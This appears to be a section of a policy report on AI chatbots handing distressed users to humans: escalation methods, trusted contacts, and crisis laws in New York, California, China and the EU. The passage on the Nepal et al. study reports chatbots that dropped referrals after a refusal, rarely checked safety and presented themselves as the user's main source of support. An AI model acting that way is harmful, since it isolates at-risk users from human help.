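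When OpenAI launched alerts to parents of teenagers in September 2025, it admitted that some would go out when there was no real danger, but said this was better than staying silent (Jackson, 2025, *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm*). The best reason for this choice is that death is irreversible, whereas a family can usually recover from an awkward, unnecessary conversation.

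A missed handover can also leave a user without human support. In the survey of 202 adults, 16.3% said AI was their only support, and 70% of them had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year. The clinicians Tang and colleagues interviewed generally defended referrals. One admitted that giving only a crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them", but another thought it too risky for a chatbot to attempt anything else, because nobody can predict how the user will react.

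The first reason to limit handovers is users' autonomy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described the company's approach as "Treat our adult users like adults". He was explaining what ChatGPT should be willing to discuss, but the same principle supports letting adults decide who learns about their distress. Being heard may also help. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a study in which 3% of users of the companion chatbot Replika said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The share is small and self-reported, but an early handover might have cut those conversations short.

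Human time is scarce too. A reviewer who reads a novelist's murder scene isn't reading the message from someone with a plan for tonight.

Needless handovers can also do irreversible harm. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* notes that people often call emergency services in crises that need no immediate medical care, and that the police who respond sometimes arrest, injure or shoot the person in crisis. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports showing a phone number or messaging a trusted sister on fairly weak evidence, but gives much less support to sending an armed officer.

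### Asking before escalating

A graded system starts with mild responses and moves to stronger ones as the evidence grows. A clinician in Tang and colleagues' study described how professionals do this for suicide risk. They ask whether the person has a plan, intends to carry it out and has the means, and each yes raises their concern. They may also ask the person to rate their intent from one to five.

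Chatbots can ask such questions, but often haven't. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists criticized chatbots for failing to assess risk properly, being too vague and not connecting users to crisis resources. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read Rottenberg's conversations for the radio story, said she would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking what they had been like that day and what had happened just before they started.

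Sona's developers instruct it to ask a direct safety question when indirect signs appear together, such as giving possessions away and sudden calm after depression. The man who wanted his sister to have all his passwords might have been asked such a question before anyone contacted her.

Asking flagged users about suicidal thoughts can remove many false alarms. Suppose 12 of every 100 flagged users are in danger, as in the earlier worked example. Suppose also that 80% of those in danger say yes when the chatbot asks, and 5% of the others do too (both percentages are invented). About 14 people would say yes, and 69% of them would be in danger, so reviewers could see those 14 first. About 2.8% of the 86 who say no would still be in danger, so the system should keep a crisis number on the screen for everyone who says no. The method would work much less well if users learned that saying yes could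 bring the police.

### A person who joins the conversation

Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, would like a trained person to join the chat at some point and ask whether they can help. The user wouldn't have to find a phone number or start again with a stranger on another service. But the 202 adults surveyed were sharply divided over immediate connection to a human, so offering it would be better than imposing it. The offer should say who would join, what they could read and whether they could call the police. A clinician in Tang and colleagues' study suggested letting the user choose between calling and texting, because even a small choice can restore some sense of control.

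Sona's experience supports offering text. In the second phase, 28 of the 98 successful contacts were by text message. The one participant who reported current suicidal thoughts didn't answer the phone but did reply to texts.

Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) compared apps with and without human staff. Its researchers worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test five therapy apps in more than 3,100 exchanges covering 13 conditions. The two best, Alongside and Sonar, are used through schools and combine AI with human oversight. In simulated crises, both had a trained person phone the guardian within 15 minutes. Wysa, a popular app with no human oversight, failed to recognize psychiatric emergencies and was rated an "unacceptable" risk.

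The other two apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the testing. More than 3 million users lost their support without warning or a referral to other care, which is also a failure to hand over.

The comparison favors human staff, but staffing wasn't the only difference. A school can already have a guardian's number and a counselor in the building. The published summary also leaves out how often the two school apps would phone a guardian needlessly, and whether a real teenager would confide in the app again after such a call.

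### Contacts agreed in advance

Choosing a contact before a crisis avoids some of the surprise that Sona's users described. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, advises users to discuss in advance what support would look like, and not to rely on the feature alone. That conversation could address the fears of the young adults in the focus groups. For example, a user might ask his sister to phone after an alert but not to question him at every family dinner.

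Wilcox also points out that the user may feel worse if the chosen person doesn't accept the invitation. Anybody who wants to avoid an alert can use another account. The feature is probably most useful to people who already have someone they trust but find it hard to call that person on a bad night.

### Staying while the user finds help

Many people will turn down the first referral. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how 17 chatbots respond to such refusals, using 2,550 scripted conversations. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then declined outside help for as long as the chatbot kept recommending it, up to ten times.

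Every chatbot recommended help at first. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it after the user refused once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. Chatbots that kept recommending help didn't necessarily check on the user's safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the user had changed the subject. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal.

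Of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged users to seek help, only 2.0% asked what kept the user from seeking it. Repeating the same phone number doesn't help a user who fears being a burden or one who can't leave a sick husband, because each needs a different kind of help.

Staying in the conversation could also make other people seem less necessary, because the chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues tested two versions, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner. Their tests used the models without the extra instructions and safety layers of consumer apps, so ordinary users may see different behavior.

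Ajmani and Nguyen propose "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot prepares the user to contact a person. It might help the user think of someone safe, decide what to say and practice saying it. Whiteside thought ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. ChatGPT and Rottenberg could then have worked out one sentence for her to read aloud at her next appointment.

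## Laws that require a human response

Until late 2025, companies largely decided for themselves whether a chatbot would hand over a user in distress. New York, California and China have since made some form of handover compulsory. The two American laws require a referral. China's rules require an alert to a guardian or emergency contact, and an earlier draft would have required a human to take over the conversation.

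### Referrals in New York and California

The State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) prohibits anyone from offering an AI companion without a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect these in what a user says, then refer the user to a crisis service such as 988. The law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Mitrani in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. Operators don't have to report anything to the state.

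The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to publish the details on their websites. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

New York's definition of a companion covers only systems that remember earlier sessions to personalize the conversation, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about the user's personal life. California's definition covers any chatbot that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs. Both laws exempt bots used only for customer service. California also exempts simple voice assistants and video-game characters that can't discuss subjects outside the game.

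If the man who was sorting out his household accounts lived in California, a general assistant that remembers him and chats about his family could well count as a companion. In New York it might not, because it might never ask him an unprompted emotional question. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) finds both laws somewhat unclear on whether they cover general-purpose chatbots. Even if the law covered his chatbot, it might not have to refer him, since that duty depends on a user expressing suicidal thoughts and he mentioned only passwords.

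Neither law requires more than a referral, so neither would have required anyone to alert Adam Raine's parents. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times, it was already doing much of what these laws now require.

From July 1, 2027, operators in California must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million users, a detector with 99% specificity would produce 11,335 referrals a week, and one with 99.9% specificity about 2,350. Both would reach the same 1,350 people in danger, but the less accurate detector would seem almost five times as active. California law limits the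 report to the listed items, so a company that wants to disclose its error rate has to do so elsewhere.

Anyone injured by a violation of California's law can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater. A bereaved family would have to show that the violation caused the injury. This could be hard if the company's only failure was leaving out a phone number, because the user might never have called it.

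Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve states with companion laws by September 2026 in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Hawaii's was already in force, and they listed nine more as taking effect in 2027: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, the crisis rules that states enacted in 2026 require operators to recognize suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct users to outside resources, which is again a referral. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* describes the same pattern in Connecticut's law, signed in June.

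The newer laws differ more in how people can enforce them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that users can sue under both Washington's and Oregon's laws, and that Oregon's sets the damages in advance. California and New York have also added protections for children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that California's include limits on chatbot sessions. In October, New York banned certain chatbot behavior with children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

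### From takeover to alert in China

On December 27, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed a much stronger duty in draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* includes an English translation. Under the draft, "human operators shall take over" the conversation if a user explicitly raises suicide or self-harm, and the company must also contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

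The final rules no longer require a human to take over, though a company may still choose to bring in a person. The regulators also removed human takeover from the list of measures that a company's safety assessment must cover. Five government bodies issued the final version in April 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15. Article 13 sets two levels of response. When a company finds that a user is in an extreme emotional state, the chatbot must produce soothing content and encourage the user to seek help. When a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene, for example by providing assistance, and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. The English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* and the Japanese one in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) agree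 on these requirements.

Geopolitechs interprets the change as pragmatic, and usage figures support that interpretation. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. If 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT's weekly users, about 520,000 people would have needed a human to take over the conversation.

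Singer and Sheehan report a different objection to the draft from Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law. A user who thinks a sensitive conversation is private could become more distressed when another person suddenly joins it. This is a good argument against an unannounced takeover, but a weaker one against offering a person and letting the user decide. The survey of 202 adults also supports letting the user decide, since about as many ranked an immediate human connection first as ranked it last. The draft's wording left little room for giving users that choice.

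The final rules no longer require a stranger to take over the chat, but they still require an alert to the user's emergency contact. Some users will fear the alert more, because they will still have to face the parent or spouse who was alerted. Article 13 requires companies to protect users' privacy, but it doesn't specify how much an alert may reveal or make an exception for users who are afraid of their emergency contact.

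On the other hand, a compulsory alert doesn't depend on users finding a feature in the settings, as ChatGPT's Trusted Contact does, and that is Trusted Contact's main weakness. The draft required contact details only from minors and older users. Under the final rules, companies must collect necessary information from users in general, such as age and a guardian or emergency contact. This should reach more people, although someone determined to avoid an alert can enter a false number.

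The duty to contact somebody also applies when a user is facing or has suffered a major financial loss. If a retired woman told her AI companion that she had just sent her savings to a scammer, the company would have to call her son. Alerting someone might be easier to justify in her case than in a suicidal crisis, because a quick call to the bank could still stop the payment.

### Which conversations the Chinese rules cover

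The final rules apply only to services that provide sustained emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants and educational tools if these don't provide it. The rules therefore don't cover someone who discloses a suicide plan to an exempt homework helper, and it is unclear when a general assistant counts as a companion.

Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal that Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write China's technical standards, made while the rules were still a draft. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system is actively recognizing the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and the system uses a structured empathetic style. Under this test, a company could avoid the duty to alert anyone by making its assistant less empathetic and switching off emotion recognition.

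Several companies responded to the final rules by removing their companion features. Tencent removed the feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on June 30. According to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026), Doubao told users on July 3 that its customized agents would go offline on July 15, and Alibaba's Qwen announced a similar shutdown the next day. Doubao attributed the decision to "product function adjustments". The rules contain many other duties, including limits on emotional dependence and a ban on virtual partners for minors, so the duty to alert relatives may have had little influence on these decisions.

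Some users lost companions they had relied on for years, including characters modeled on dead relatives, according to Just Security. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to its companion app Maoxiang. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes how operators of other chatbots reported an influx of users and began asking for identification. If distressed users move to smaller apps with weaker detectors, a rule meant to bring in their families could leave them with less protection. Nobody has published figures on this or on how many alerts companies have sent.

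| Rules | In force | Required handover | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 5, 2025 | Referral | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Referral | Lawsuits for at least $1,000 per violation |
| China, draft | Never | Takeover and alert | Warnings, suspension of the service |
| China, final | July 15, 2026 | Alert, plus other assistance | Fines, suspension of the service |

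China's fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A company could owe that much in New York after two days. The threat of losing the service is much more serious and may encourage companies to send alerts on weak evidence.

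### Human review of decisions in Europe

For uncertain or consequential decisions, two European laws require human involvement. Neither sets a confidence threshold.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, such as a loan refusal, that has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or a specific law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

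Suppose the lender in the opening example is in Europe, and its model declines an applicant with 97% confidence. The lender refers applicants to a loan officer only when confidence is below 90%, so it wouldn't refer her. Under Article 22 she can still ask for a loan officer, and she may be able to point out a mistake in the data, such as missed payments on her file that belong to another woman with the same name. A handover that the affected person starts can catch confident errors that a threshold misses. But it can't catch all of them, because a borrower who was wrongly approved for a loan she can't repay is unlikely to complain.

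The lender also needs staff for these requests. If its model declines 250 of the 850 applications it decides alone, and a fifth of those applicants ask for a review, the loan officers will have 200 cases instead of 150.

A lender can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on the model's output. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score.

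The second law, the EU AI Act of 2024, regulates the design and use of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and the triage of emergency calls. Under Article 14, a person must be able to understand the system's limits, remain alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The organization that uses the system must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A system that never hands over a case on its own could comply, as long as a person could step in.

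The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The best threshold for handing a case to a human depends on how serious an error would be, the resources a review takes and the reviewer's accuracy, so a single legal threshold would make little sense. A regulator could instead require each company to disclose its threshold and its AI system's error rate on the cases it does not hand over.

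These laws offer little to a suicidal chatbot user. Geopolitechs points out that the AI Act doesn't automatically treat consumer companion chatbots as high-risk, although the Commission could add them later. The GDPR might make an alert harder to send. When a life is at risk, it generally lets a company share health data without consent only if the person is incapable of consenting, and a user who is typing coherent messages may not meet that test.

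### Should a therapist's duty extend to chatbot companies?

In the United States, courts could also require a human response by extending a duty that already applies to therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

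In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), a suit brought by a victim's parents, the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an intended victim once they know, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The court acknowledged the importance of confidentiality but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Depending on the case, the therapist's duty could mean warning the victim or calling the police.

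The argument for extending the duty to chatbot companies is that they can be in a similar position. Users tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, so the company may be the only one that knows about a threat. It already scans conversations and can easily contact the police. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's staff had read the perpetrator's conversations, and some of them wanted to call the police. A legal duty would have given the company's leaders a reason, beyond company policy, to listen to them.

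One argument against extending the duty to chatbot companies is that it rests on a special relationship. A therapist accepts a patient, examines them and has professional training in judging danger, while a chatbot company may know a user only through a few typed messages. California's courts have been reluctant to extend such duties to people who aren't therapists. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the state's Supreme Court refused to hold pastors liable for failing to refer a suicidal young man to a professional.

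Liability could also lead to far too many reports. A company that fails to report a real threat might pay large damages, but the harm from a needless report falls mostly on the user. In the earlier example of emotional risk, the best threshold was about 1%. If the company bears only a tenth of the harm from a needless report, its best threshold falls to about 0.1%. At that level of risk, it would report roughly a thousand harmless people for each dangerous one.

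People might also stop confiding in chatbots, as some already do with therapists. In a 2014 study comparing American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims increased homicides by about 5%. Edwards suggested that violent patients may avoid treatment, or that therapists may avoid treating them. The estimate is only weak evidence about chatbots, because the states differ in many other ways and a chatbot isn't a treatment. Still, it suggests that a duty to warn could lead to some deaths as well as prevent others.

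California has since narrowed the duty for therapists. Under a 1985 statute, a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's standard for telling the police is broader in one respect, because it requires an imminent and credible risk but no identifiable victim. If the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator identified no victim in the conversations, even a therapist in California might not have been liable for keeping quiet.

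A narrower duty for companies seems more defensible than a full extension. It could begin only when a trained reviewer has read a conversation and concluded that the user poses a serious danger to somebody else. Companies would then not be liable for every threat their detectors missed, but their leaders could not overrule the reviewer and do nothing. The law could also protect companies from lawsuits over reports they make in good faith. A company could escape the duty by employing no reviewers, so lawmakers would also have to require large services to employ them.

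Even fully extending the Tarasoff duty to AI companies would do little for users in danger of suicide, because the duty concerns violence against others. In Bellah v. Greenson (1978), a California appeals court declined to extend it to a psychiatrist who hadn't warned a young woman's parents that she was suicidal. Therapists still have to treat suicidal patients with reasonable care, which can include steps to prevent a suicide. But applying the Tarasoff duty to OpenAI would not, by itself, have required the company to contact the parents of Adam Raine or Sophie Rottenberg.
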